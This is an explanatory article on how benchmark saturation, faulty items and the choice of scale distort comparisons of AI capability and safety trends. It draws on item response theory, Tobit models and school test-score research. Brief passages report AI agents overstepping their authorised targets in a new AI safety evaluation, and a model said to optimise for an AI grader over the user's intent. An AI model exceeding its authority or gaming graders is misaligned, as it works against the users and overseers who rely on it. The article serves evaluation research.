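# Comparing capability and safety trends in AI models when benchmarks saturate

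## What is being compared when capability is said to outrun safety?

The capability–safety gap is the claimed distance between what artificial intelligence models can do and how safely they behave, or the change in that distance over time. The evidence for it usually comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions, prompts or tasks) that evaluators give to many models. They mark each item as a pass or fail, and the share of passes is the model's raw score. For instance, MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, so a model that solves 490 has a raw score of 98%.

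Developers publish benchmark scores for safety as well as ability. Whether a chart comparing how fast the two rise is meaningful depends on what the scores measure. In psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities from test answers, a raw score is distinct from the latent trait behind it, written θ (theta). The trait is the unobserved level of an ability, or of a disposition such as honesty, that makes a pass more or less likely. Both differ from the real-world property people care about, such as whether a company can safely give a model unsupervised access to its customers' records.

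A raw score depends on the model, the test items and the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists two scores for one model on the same test, a collection of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects model and test), which lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning state between requests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% score. Because people use a model and its harness as a single system, it is fair to say that the two runs measured two systems. A trend over several years therefore needs comparable harnesses throughout.

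The step from trait to real-world property is harder to see in the numbers. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis gave the later GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 37.6% for alignment (roughly, how well a model's behaviour follows what people intend), four times the previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the figure but still finds the model "pretty misaligned", because it pursues whatever an AI grader will rate highly and loses track of what the user wanted. Both judgements can be correct, since asking permission in an insurance task and understanding a vague request are different behaviours. Capability scores have the same weakness. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that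 developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it generally, and that few benchmarks aim to capture the complexity of real work.

### What a safety score counts

A higher capability score means a more able model, but safety scores have no such shared direction. They come from several kinds of measurement, and whether these reflect a single trait is an open empirical question.

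| Safety score | What evaluators count | Which way is good |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests that the model declines | High |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the model declines | Low |
| Truthfulness | Questions that the model answers truthfully | High |
| Dangerous knowledge | Questions on, say, pathogens or hacking that the model answers correctly | Low |
| Agent misconduct | Tasks in which the model oversteps its authority | Low |

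Some evaluators publish the opposite measure, such as the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, so readers have to check whether a higher score means a safer model. Evaluators also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal score but be useless.

Truthfulness is hard to separate from knowledge. A model may give a false answer because it repeats a popular misconception or because it doesn't know and guesses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. This accuracy is a capability score. Suppose two models each know 60 out of 100 facts. On the remaining 40, one admits it doesn't know and the other invents answers. Both have an accuracy of 60%, and only a separate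 count of wrong answers would distinguish them.

Dangerous knowledge is a capability, but a higher score on a test of it counts as less safe. General improvement in a model's biology or computer science therefore makes the model look less safe, even if its conduct has not changed. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% by guessing, so the safest result is about 25% rather than zero.

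OpenAI built a test for misconduct by agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence). It checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Plotting these results beside capability requires inverting them first, so that 48% and 0% misconduct become 52% and 100% good conduct.

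### From the score to the trait

To reason about the trait behind a score one needs a rule that connects the two. The simplest such rule makes the chance of passing an item depend only on the distance between the model's trait level θ and the item's difficulty b:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When θ equals b the chance is 50%. It climbs towards 100% as θ increases, and never quite arrives.

| θ − b | Chance of a pass | Passes per failure |
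|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 |

The trait increases by the same amount from each row to the next, but the first step adds 23 percentage points and the last adds only 3. Solving the formula for the trait gives θ − b = ln(P/(1 − P)), the natural logarithm of passes divided by failures. Statisticians call this the log-odds and measure it in logits. It has no upper limit, and on this scale a rise from 95% to 98% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 73%.

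Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so the curve for the total score is flatter than the curve for any one item. This formula belongs to a family of statistical models called item response theory, which has richer versions that allow for other differences between items. In both cases the curve is still S-shaped. Epoch AI applies this S-shape to whole benchmarks and points out that a bad model and a far worse one both score 0%, while a good model and a far better one both score 100%, so scores distinguish models only in the middle of the range.

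### How common saturation is

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. The ceiling is the highest score possible in practice, which can be below 100% if some items are faulty. For example, OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

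The fullest count of saturated benchmarks comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which compared 60 text-based benchmarks for language models on 14 properties. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the benchmark's ceiling, as far as it can be inferred from the scores. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new generation of models may end. The definition does not include human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

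To measure this they built an index from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ (both as proportions) and the number of items n. The noise in the difference between the two scores is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n]

and the index is exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE. It equals 1 when the five leaders tie and sinks towards 0 as they spread out. On MATH-500 the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The noise comes to 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues regard 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. Of these, 14 reached 0.9.

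That count needs some care because the formula uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Five models that bunch together at 79% therefore count as saturating the test. This happened with LiveBench, a regularly renewed benchmark with an index of 0.99, though Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation. Their noise estimate is also generous. They divide by √n, where ordinary sampling theory would divide by n, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With n, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which is low on their scale, even though the difference in scores, at 1.4 standard errors, would still fail a conventional significance test. When they tried n on the whole set, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking is therefore fairly solid,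 but "nearly half" depends on the choice of √n, and another choice would also have been reasonable.

Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released within the past two years. The difference is not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that considered the benchmarks' properties together. The other was size: larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger n reduces the noise in the saturation formula.

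Several popular safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test sets fared no better than public ones, although the sample included only four private ones, too few for a firm conclusion. Neither requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice nor avoiding templated questions helped. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable only before adjusting for age, as they averaged 33 months old and English-only ones 49. The paper recommends regular renewal, but LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which both add new items over time, are in the saturated half. Expert curation has better support, since benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

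Almost all of the 60 tests measure capability. The few exceptions include AIR-Bench, which takes its risk categories from regulations and policies, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which the index was a moderate 0.55. The study therefore cannot settle whether safety tests saturate sooner or later than capability tests, and comparing the two trends requires knowing this.

### From floor to near-ceiling in nineteen months

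Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI among the expert-made benchmarks that had not yet saturated. It is a series of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Results on its second version show how quickly such a judgment can become outdated. In May 2025, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) listed a best score of 3.0% in *ARC-AGI-2*, shared by OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini. They added that scores under 5% were generally not meaningful, since they probably came from noise or lucky pattern matches. By March 2026, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reported a median score of 26.0% for eleven systems on the official leaderboard.

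Scores rose even more sharply within the yearly ARC Prize contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private puzzles went from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. The entries run on modest hardware. One, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), ran an open-source language model for twelve hours on four graphics processors, without internet access, and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

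The figures come from different sets of puzzles and different kinds of system, so they do not form a consistent growth curve. Still, the best scores rose from a level indistinguishable from noise to within ten points of the maximum in about nineteen months. ARC-AGI-2 was too hard to rank the leading models at the start of that period and had little room left to separate them by the end.

### Three meanings of "the gap is widening"

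A person who says the gap is widening may mean that capability is rising while safety is falling. This claim is the easiest to check because it requires only the direction of each trend, not a common unit, once all safety scores are set up so that higher means safer. OpenAI's figures on misconduct are evidence against it for the behaviour they cover, since GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and overstepped less often. But the figures come from one developer's test of one behaviour, and they would not show a fall in honesty or a rise in dangerous knowledge.

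Capability and safety may also both be rising, with safety rising more slowly. Testing this claim requires comparing the sizes of the two gains. For the same pair of models, the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, rose 6.9 points, from 65.7% to 72.6%, while good conduct on the misconduct test rose 48 points, from 52% to 100%. These gains don't show that safety grew seven times as fast as capability, because a point on one test has no known equivalent on the other. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't solve the problem either, because a score of 100% means dividing by zero failures. One can infer only that GPT-6 Astra is well above the difficulty of those particular items, by an unknown distance.

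The claim can also mean that safety is too low for the capability that models have reached. This can be true even while safety improves faster than capability, since people give more able models more access and more work. If the rate of serious misconduct fell tenfold while the number of tasks grew a hundredfold, there would be ten times as many incidents. Mowshowitz has this kind of worry about GPT-6.2 Astra. He grants that the model is highly intelligent, but calls its lack of wisdom part of a "nightmare combination" at a time when AI is close to automating AI research. A quadrupled alignment score does not resolve this worry, and no pair of trend lines could, because it depends on how much safety a given level of capability requires. Benchmarks do not supply that standard, so people have to set it based on what a model will be allowed to do and how much harm they are prepared to risk.

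## How does a ceiling distort the gap between two trends?

Even if capability and safety improve by the same amount with every generation of models, a chart of raw scores can show the gap between them widening and then closing, because the S-shaped curve turns equal gains in a trait into unequal gains in a score. In a made-up example with five generations, capability starts at 0 logits, level with the difficulty of its test. Safety starts at −2 logits, and both rise by 1 logit per generation. All items on a test are equally hard, so the total score follows the formula for a single item. The example also assumes that a logit of capability and a logit of safety are the same size, which nobody has established for real tests.

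| Generation | Capability trait | Capability score | Safety trait | Safety score | Raw gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | −2 | 12% | 38 |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 1 | 73% | 22 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 2 | 88% | 10 |

The latent gap, the distance between the two traits, is 2 logits in every row. But someone who saw only the scores from generation 2 onwards would report that safety had closed more than three quarters of the gap with capability.

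This happens because the curve flattens as scores approach the ceiling. A small gain of g logits adds about g × P(1 − P) to a score of P. The multiplier P(1 − P) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.105 at 88% and 0.018 at 98%. By generation 5, when safety is at 88% and capability is at 98%, a small improvement in safety adds about six times as many points as an equal improvement in capability. When both traits grow at the same rate, the raw gap is widest where the two scores are equally far above and below 50%, as they are in generation 2, and it shrinks from then on.

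If capability instead rises by 1.5 logits a generation and safety follows the same path as before, the latent gap doubles from 2 logits to 4. The capability scores become 50%, 82%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%, and the raw gaps are 38, 55, 45, 26 and 12 points. The final gap is less than two points larger than in the original example, where the latent gap did not grow. With 500 items per test, the sampling error in the final gap would be about 1.6 points, roughly the difference between the two examples. The examples differ more in the middle generations (55 points against 46 in generation 2), so a record that begins only once capability is near its ceiling misses the generations that best distinguish them.

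### Which of the two tests is near its ceiling

The direction of the error depends on which test is saturated. In each row below, both traits rise by 1 logit from one generation to the next.

| Test near its ceiling | Capability score | Safety score | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 95% → 98% | 50% → 73% | Safety is catching up |
| Safety only | 50% → 73% | 95% → 98% | Safety has stalled |
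| Both | 95% → 98% | 95% → 98% | Neither is moving much |

When both tests are saturated, even a large divergence is hard to see in the scores. If capability rose from 3 logits to 5 while safety rose from 3 to 4, the latent gap would grow from 0 to 1 logit, but the scores would be 99% and 98%.

If a safety test consists of clear-cut cases, it could plausibly saturate while capability tests do not. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave 20,986 multiple-choice items to 114 models and set aside 8% of the items because every text-generating model chose the same answer. Most of these were items that all the models got right, and safety items made up a large share. The safety items asked models to pick the better of two or more responses, so the results show that models agree when judging safe conduct, which is easier than behaving safely. Still, a test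 full of such items could hardly detect an improvement.

Saturation can hide a growing risk on tests of dangerous knowledge. Once models answer nearly every question about pathogens correctly, their scores stop rising, so the danger appears to have levelled off even though the models may be learning as fast as before.

There is some direct evidence that models with tied scores can differ in ways the scores don't capture. *SimGuide* (2026) ran the same benchmark on three models to compare several ways of informing an AI agent about a user's preferences. With Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, the benchmark distinguished the methods in all five comparisons. It did so in three comparisons with GPT-4o and only two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the failed comparisons were between methods that already had perfect scores on most tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026)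 examined transcripts of how models reached their answers on items they had solved correctly. The transcripts helped predict how the models would do on harder items, which the saturated scores could no longer predict reliably.

### Plotting failures in place of passes

Plotting failure rates instead of success rates doesn't change the size of the gap on an ordinary axis, because subtracting one failure rate from the other gives the same number of points. The comparison does change if one divides the rates or plots them on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. These are the failures in the original example, with the latent gap fixed at 2 logits.

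| Generation | Capability failures | Safety failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 12% | 50% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 27% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 12% | 6.6 |

The same ten scores can therefore be reported as safety closing in on capability, because the gap shrinks from 38 points to 10, or as safety falling further behind, because the ratio of safety failures to capability failures rises from 1.8 to 6.6.

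Ratios of failure rates have an advantage near the ceiling. The failure rate there is close to exp(−(θ − b)), so each extra logit divides it by about 2.7, however high the trait already is. If the example continued, the ratio would level off at e², or about 7.4, as it should when the latent gap is constant. The ratio also separates the two cases that are hard to tell apart from the raw gap. With capability growing at 1.5 logits a generation, the final ratio is 48 instead of 6.6.

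This depends on very few failures. In the fast-growth case, the last model fails 0.25% of capability items, or 1.2 items out of 500 on average. It has a 29% chance of passing all 500, which would make the ratio impossible to calculate. One item with a wrong answer key would nearly double its expected failures.

### Faulty items as a lower ceiling

Wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. If 5% of the items on the capability test are faulty and mark every correct answer wrong, the ceiling is 95%, and each expected score is 0.95 times what it would be without the faults. The model at 4 logits scores 93.3% instead of 98.2%. Converting scores to log-odds without accounting for the faulty items makes the distortion worse, because the model appears to be at 2.6 logits and its last generation of progress appears to be 0.4 logits instead of 1.

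Dividing the score by the ceiling before converting it to logits corrects the distortion, but this requires knowing the ceiling very precisely. With the true ceiling of 95%, a score of 93.3% correctly converts to 4 logits. An analyst who believed the ceiling was 96% would get 3.5, and one who believed it was 94% would get 4.9. An error of one point in either direction therefore shifts the result by around half a generation of progress or more.

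Unequal ceilings can also make equal traits appear to differ. If 5% of capability items and 15% of safety items are faulty, a model that is perfect on both traits will score 95% and 85%, a ten-point gap that will never close. Error rates do vary this much between tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, describes an audit of 15 benchmark sets that removed 5.3% of the items overall, with the share ranging from 0.6% to 18.2% across sets. It also cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors.

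Auditing a benchmark can change how much progress its scores appear to show. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed the 138 of 500 software tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of these (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With that ceiling, the failure rate on sound tasks would have fallen from about 10% to 3%, a gain of about 1.2 logits, compared with 0.35 for the uncorrected scores.

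In physics, most of the apparent room for improvement came from flawed questions and grading errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded answers on three benchmarks drawn from public sources and discarded flawed questions, which raised average scores by 46 points. The experts blamed the model in only four of the 152 cases they audited.

However, models sometimes pass faulty items, so subtracting the error rate from 100% does not give a reliable ceiling. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning drew on release notes that it had evidently seen in training. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month gain, although earlier models may have solved some of them too. The calculated 1.2 logits could therefore be far too high. The problem is worse in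 SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers judge about 30% of its tasks to be broken, yet the leading score is 80.3%, so models must be passing some broken tasks. In some of these tasks, the automatic checks are too weak to reject an incomplete fix.

These passes are easy to miss because auditors usually inspect only the items that models fail. OpenAI chose the SWE-bench Verified tasks that way, as did the Jais audit. This approach finds errors that lower scores but misses most of the errors that raise them.

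Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, also began with failed items, but they checked whether models still failed once the benchmark's own errors were fixed. From a sample of 300 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one. They did the same for 14 other benchmarks generally regarded as saturated. On most of the cleaned sets, no model got everything right. For example, one question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen because there is no spoon, and says that "it" gets full of ink. Most models answered incorrectly when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Some of the last few per cent missing from models' scores, which people had dismissed as label noise, was therefore genuine failure. These failures matter most for safety, because a rare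 failure may be the one that causes harm.

Land and Bikel offer a way to find bad labels without inspecting every item. They give each item its own ceiling, d, in a formula with four parameters:

P(pass) = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance of passing at very low ability, b is the difficulty, and a is the discrimination, or how sharply passing depends on ability. More able models pass a sound item more often, but they pass less often when the answer key is wrong, because their correct answers don't match it. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling d set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and flag the item when the zero ceiling fits better. Of the 200 items they flagged most strongly, 95% were mislabelled according to GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models. A low ceiling can also mean that an item is ambiguous or too hard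 for even the best models, so someone still has to read the flagged items.

Errors in benchmark problems seem to affect models' rankings less than they affect scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an audit of the benchmark's 350 research-level mathematics problems led to 135 corrections and 12 removals. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that scores then rose across the board while the order of the models stayed similar. That is reassuring for anyone choosing the best model, but the gap between two trends depends on how far apart the scores are.

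### Ceilings in tests of people

Psychologists have long had the same problem measuring improvement in people who reach the maximum score on a test. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a review that found ceiling effects in at least a quarter of the memory tasks in which people learn lists of 9 to 15 words.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, measured how much a ceiling distorts an estimated trend by using simulated data, for which the true trend is known. They generated scores for 200 people on five occasions. The average rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5, and each person's improvement was unrelated to their starting score. They then capped scores at 15, 14 or 13, fitted an ordinary growth model that ignored the cap, and repeated the process 500 times.

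| Highest possible score | People at the maximum on the last occasion | Estimated growth (truth: 5.0) | Estimated correlation of start and growth (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 5.01 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 18% | 4.75 | −0.24 |
| 14 | 29% | 4.52 | −0.41 |
| 13 | 43% | 4.16 | −0.60 |

The ceiling distorts the growth estimate least. Even with 43% of people at the maximum, the estimate is only 17% too low, because everyone else still has room to improve. The false correlation between starting score and improvement is a much worse distortion, and it is the closer parallel to a capability–safety chart. People who start high seem to improve less, but only because they reach the limit sooner. The ceiling also makes straight-line growth look curved. A standard statistical test correctly favored a straight line over a curve in 95.4% of the simulations with no limit, but in none of those with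 the limit at 13.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from 608 adults aged 19 to 97, who heard a list of 12 words four times and recalled as many as they could each time. By the fourth trial, 44% of the youngest group had a perfect score, compared with 16% of the oldest. In an ordinary analysis, the youngest group appeared to learn the slowest, gaining 3.57 words against 3.81 for the oldest. Correcting for the ceiling reversed the order, with an estimated gain of 4.30 words for the youngest and 3.96 for the oldest. Neither ordering is statistically secure, since the differences are less than twice their standard errors.

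*The NHV Rehabilitation Services Program Improves Long-Term Physical Functioning*, a study of earthquake survivors, had a similar problem. The control group and the patients who received rehabilitation late started with higher physical functioning, so they had less room to improve on the scale. The researchers had to correct for this before judging the programme.

Education research suggests that a ceiling does little harm unless most scores are close to it. Many school systems judge teachers by value added, meaning how much their pupils' scores improve beyond what earlier scores would predict. A ceiling might make a good teacher look ineffective, because pupils who already have top scores cannot improve them. *Value Added to What?* (Koedel and Betts, 2010) found that ceilings had a negligible influence on these estimates over a wide range of severity, but altered them significantly under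 conditions like those of minimum-competency tests, which most pupils pass easily. On other tests, most classes contain plenty of pupils below the limit, whose progress can still be measured. Leading models on a saturated benchmark are more like pupils taking a minimum-competency test, because most of them score near the maximum.

### The Tobit growth model

The correction that Wang and colleagues used is a Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin. It treats a maximum score as censored, which means that the true value is known only to be at least that high. The growth version has two layers. Underneath, each person i has a true score y* on each occasion t, made up of a starting level, a share of that person's total change, and random error:

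y*ᵢₜ = b₀ᵢ + A(t)·b₁ᵢ + eᵢₜ

A(t) runs from 0 on the first occasion to 1 on the last, and its values in between trace the shape of growth. On top of this comes the test, which reports the true score if it is below the ceiling c and reports c otherwise:

yᵢₜ = min(y*ᵢₜ, c)

Fitting a Tobit model means finding the parameter values that make the data most probable. A score below the ceiling contributes the height of the bell curve at that score. A score at the ceiling contributes the whole area under the bell curve from the ceiling c upwards, which is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where μ is the predicted score, σ is the standard deviation of the error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If someone scored 13 out of 13, an ordinary model would count a prediction of 15 as too high, but a Tobit model does not, because a true score of 15 would also have been recorded as 13.

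At the last measurement in the simulation, the true scores had a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.7, so 43% of people would be expected to reach a ceiling of 13. That ceiling lowered the average recorded score to 11.7. The model can still recover the true mean by finding the bell curve that fits both the share of people at 13 and the spread of scores below it. It estimated growth at 5.00 under all three ceilings. Deleting everyone who reached the maximum, or treating their scores as missing, gave biased estimates because both methods discard the fact that these people did well.

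This was close to a best case, because the simulated data followed the model's assumptions. The true scores must follow the distribution the model specifies, usually a normal one, and this cannot be checked above the ceiling. The ceiling must also be known, which is easy for a list of 12 words but much harder for a benchmark with an uncertain number of faulty items. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* found that single-level Tobit models did not correct the distortion in change scores, but multilevel ones, which allow for repeated measurements of the same person, did under specific assumptions. It recommends choosing an instrument without a ceiling where possible.

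The main obstacle for AI benchmarks is that average scores rarely reach the maximum, and a Tobit model corrects only for scores that do. In the five-generation example, the model at 4 logits scores 98.2%, so it has about one chance in 9,000 of a perfect result on a 500-item test. A Tobit model with its ceiling at 100% would therefore make no correction. It would treat 95% and 98% as points on a linear scale, and progress would appear to slow, because the curve compresses scores well below the ceiling. The word-list data have some of this problem too. Recalling the twelfth word is probably harder than recalling the sixth, so the corrected gain for young adults may still be too small.

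A Tobit model uses the distribution of scores to infer what lies above the limit, and one leading model per generation does not supply such a distribution. The method is better suited to data like those in *SimGuide*, where many tasks have graded scores and a large share of the scores are exactly 1. GPT-6 Astra's 0% rate of overstepping is censored in the same sense, but a Tobit model can do little with a single score.

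## Does the answer depend on the scale?

Scores can keep rising on a scale without a ceiling, but equal distances on that scale may not represent equal amounts of ability. There are many ways to convert a percentage to a number with no upper limit, and they give different rates of improvement. The table converts the capability scores from the earlier five-generation example to log-odds, probits and passes per failure (the odds). A probit is the point on a standard bell curve with the given percentage of the area to its left.

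| Capability score | Log-odds | Probits | Passes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.18 | 7.4 |
| 95% | 3 | 1.67 | 20 |
| 98% | 4 | 2.10 | 55 |

Progress is steady in log-odds, slows in probits and accelerates in passes per failure. The gap between capability and safety in that example stays at 2 in log-odds, but shrinks from 1.18 to 0.92 in probits and grows from 0.9 to 47 in passes per failure. The models rank in the same order on all three scales.

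### Ordinal and interval scales

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. A runner who finishes second is faster than one who finishes third, but the places don't show by how much. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as long as another.

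Interval and ordinal scales differ in how much the numbers can change without losing information. An interval scale allows multiplying every number by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order, including one that stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

Ballou (2012) explains in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that the number of correct answers is not an interval scale of achievement when some questions are harder than others. Percentiles have the same flaw because they also ignore difficulty. Suppose a coding benchmark has 20 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard tasks. A model that masters the medium tasks gains 60 points, and a successor that masters the hard ones gains 20 more. If the designer had written 20 medium tasks and 60 hard ones, the same two advances would add 20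 and 60 points.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives a similar example from a 300-problem version of FrontierMath. A 20-point jump there might mean that a new training method had greatly improved models' mathematics, or that models had learned one skill that happened to solve 60 similar problems. One has to look at the problems to find out which.

### When both traits rise

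Suppose measured capability rises from c₁ one year to c₂ the next, and measured safety rises from s₁ to s₂. Which rose faster?

Even if capability and safety were each measured on a perfect interval scale, we could not tell which had improved more, just as we cannot tell whether a child grew more in centimetres or in kilograms. Multiplying every capability score by a constant k changes the gain from c₂ − c₁ to k(c₂ − c₁), which can be as large or as small as one likes, and the safety scores give no basis for choosing k.

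Making both scales run from 0 to 100 does not settle which trend is faster. If capability rises from 40 to 60 and safety from 40 to 50, capability appears to grow twice as fast. But we can rescale both tests without changing any model's rank. On the capability scale, 40 becomes 49 and 60 becomes 51. On the safety scale, 40 becomes 10 and 50 becomes 90. The endpoints stay at 0 and 100, and linear interpolation sets the scores in between. Capability now gains 2 points and safety gains 80.

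The same trick works for any pair of gains that start above 0 and end below 100. An order-preserving rescaling is a function f for which f(x) > f(y) whenever x > y. It only requires the two capability scores to satisfy 0 < f(c₁) < f(c₂) < 100, so their difference can be anything between 0 and 100. The same is true of safety under its own rescaling g, so either trait can appear to improve faster, depending on the choice of f and g.

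If capability rises while safety falls, no such rescaling can change the direction of the divergence. Since c₂ > c₁ and s₂ < s₁, f(c₂) − f(c₁) is positive for every f and g(s₂) − g(s₁) is negative for every g. The size of the divergence still depends on the scale. If both traits fall, the direction can again depend on the scale.

This guarantee covers individual scores but not averages. Suppose two models score 10 and 90 on a safety test and their successors score 30 and 75, so the average rises from 50 to 52.5. Squaring each score and dividing by 100 preserves the order of the scores, but the average then falls from 41 to 33. *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (Ho, 2007) cites 1983 work by Spencer on when a rescaling can reverse a trend in averages. An order-preserving rescaling cannot reverse the trend if the whole distribution moves in one direction, for example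 if the share of models above every cut-off rises or stays the same.

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus made a related argument about memory experiments in 1978. Researchers often report an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, extra study time might raise recall from 50% to 73% in one group and from 73% to 88% in another. The first group gains more percentage points, but both gain about 1 logit, so the interaction disappears on the logit scale. Loftus warned that many interactions can be removed by changing the scale when nobody knows how recall relates to memory strength. An interaction remains on every order-preserving scale if the groups change places, as when one rises from 40% to 60% and the other from 45% to 55%.

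### Test-score gaps in schools

*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) shows how much this matters with real data, using the reading scores of black and white children in two American surveys. The CNLSY tests the children of women in a long-running survey of young Americans, and the ECLS-K follows a national sample of children who entered kindergarten in 1998. Bond and Lang defined the gap in each grade as the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade. They then searched for order-preserving rescalings that made the gap grow as little or as much as possible.

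| Survey | Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLSY | Published | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CNLSY | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CNLSY | Most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| CNLSY | Most predictive | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| ECLS-K | Published | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ECLS-K | Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K | Most predictive | 0.50 | 0.73 |

In the CNLSY, the gap more than doubles on the published scale but nearly vanishes on another scale that keeps the children in the same order. In the ECLS-K, rescaling cuts the gap's growth from 0.35 standard deviations to 0.05.

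The extreme scales are somewhat artificial. In the CNLSY they are nearly flat over long stretches and then jump, as if only a few reading milestones mattered. Bond and Lang therefore also looked for the scale on which earlier scores best predicted later ones. In the CNLSY, this scale raised the correlation between a vocabulary test at age three and kindergarten reading only from 0.32 to 0.35, but it turned a growing gap into a slightly shrinking one. That result is uncertain for third grade, because about 18% of third graders scored above the highest kindergarten score, where the kindergarten data could not calibrate the scale. In the ECLS-K, the gap still grew on the most predictive scale, but by about a third less than on the published one.

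The largest gap that a test can register may also change. Bond and Lang calculated how large the ECLS-K gap would be if white children had all the highest scores and black children all the lowest. On the published scale, this maximum rose from 1.5 standard deviations in kindergarten to 2.2 in third grade. Over the same period, the actual gap nearly doubled in standard deviations but rose only from 27% to 33% of the maximum.

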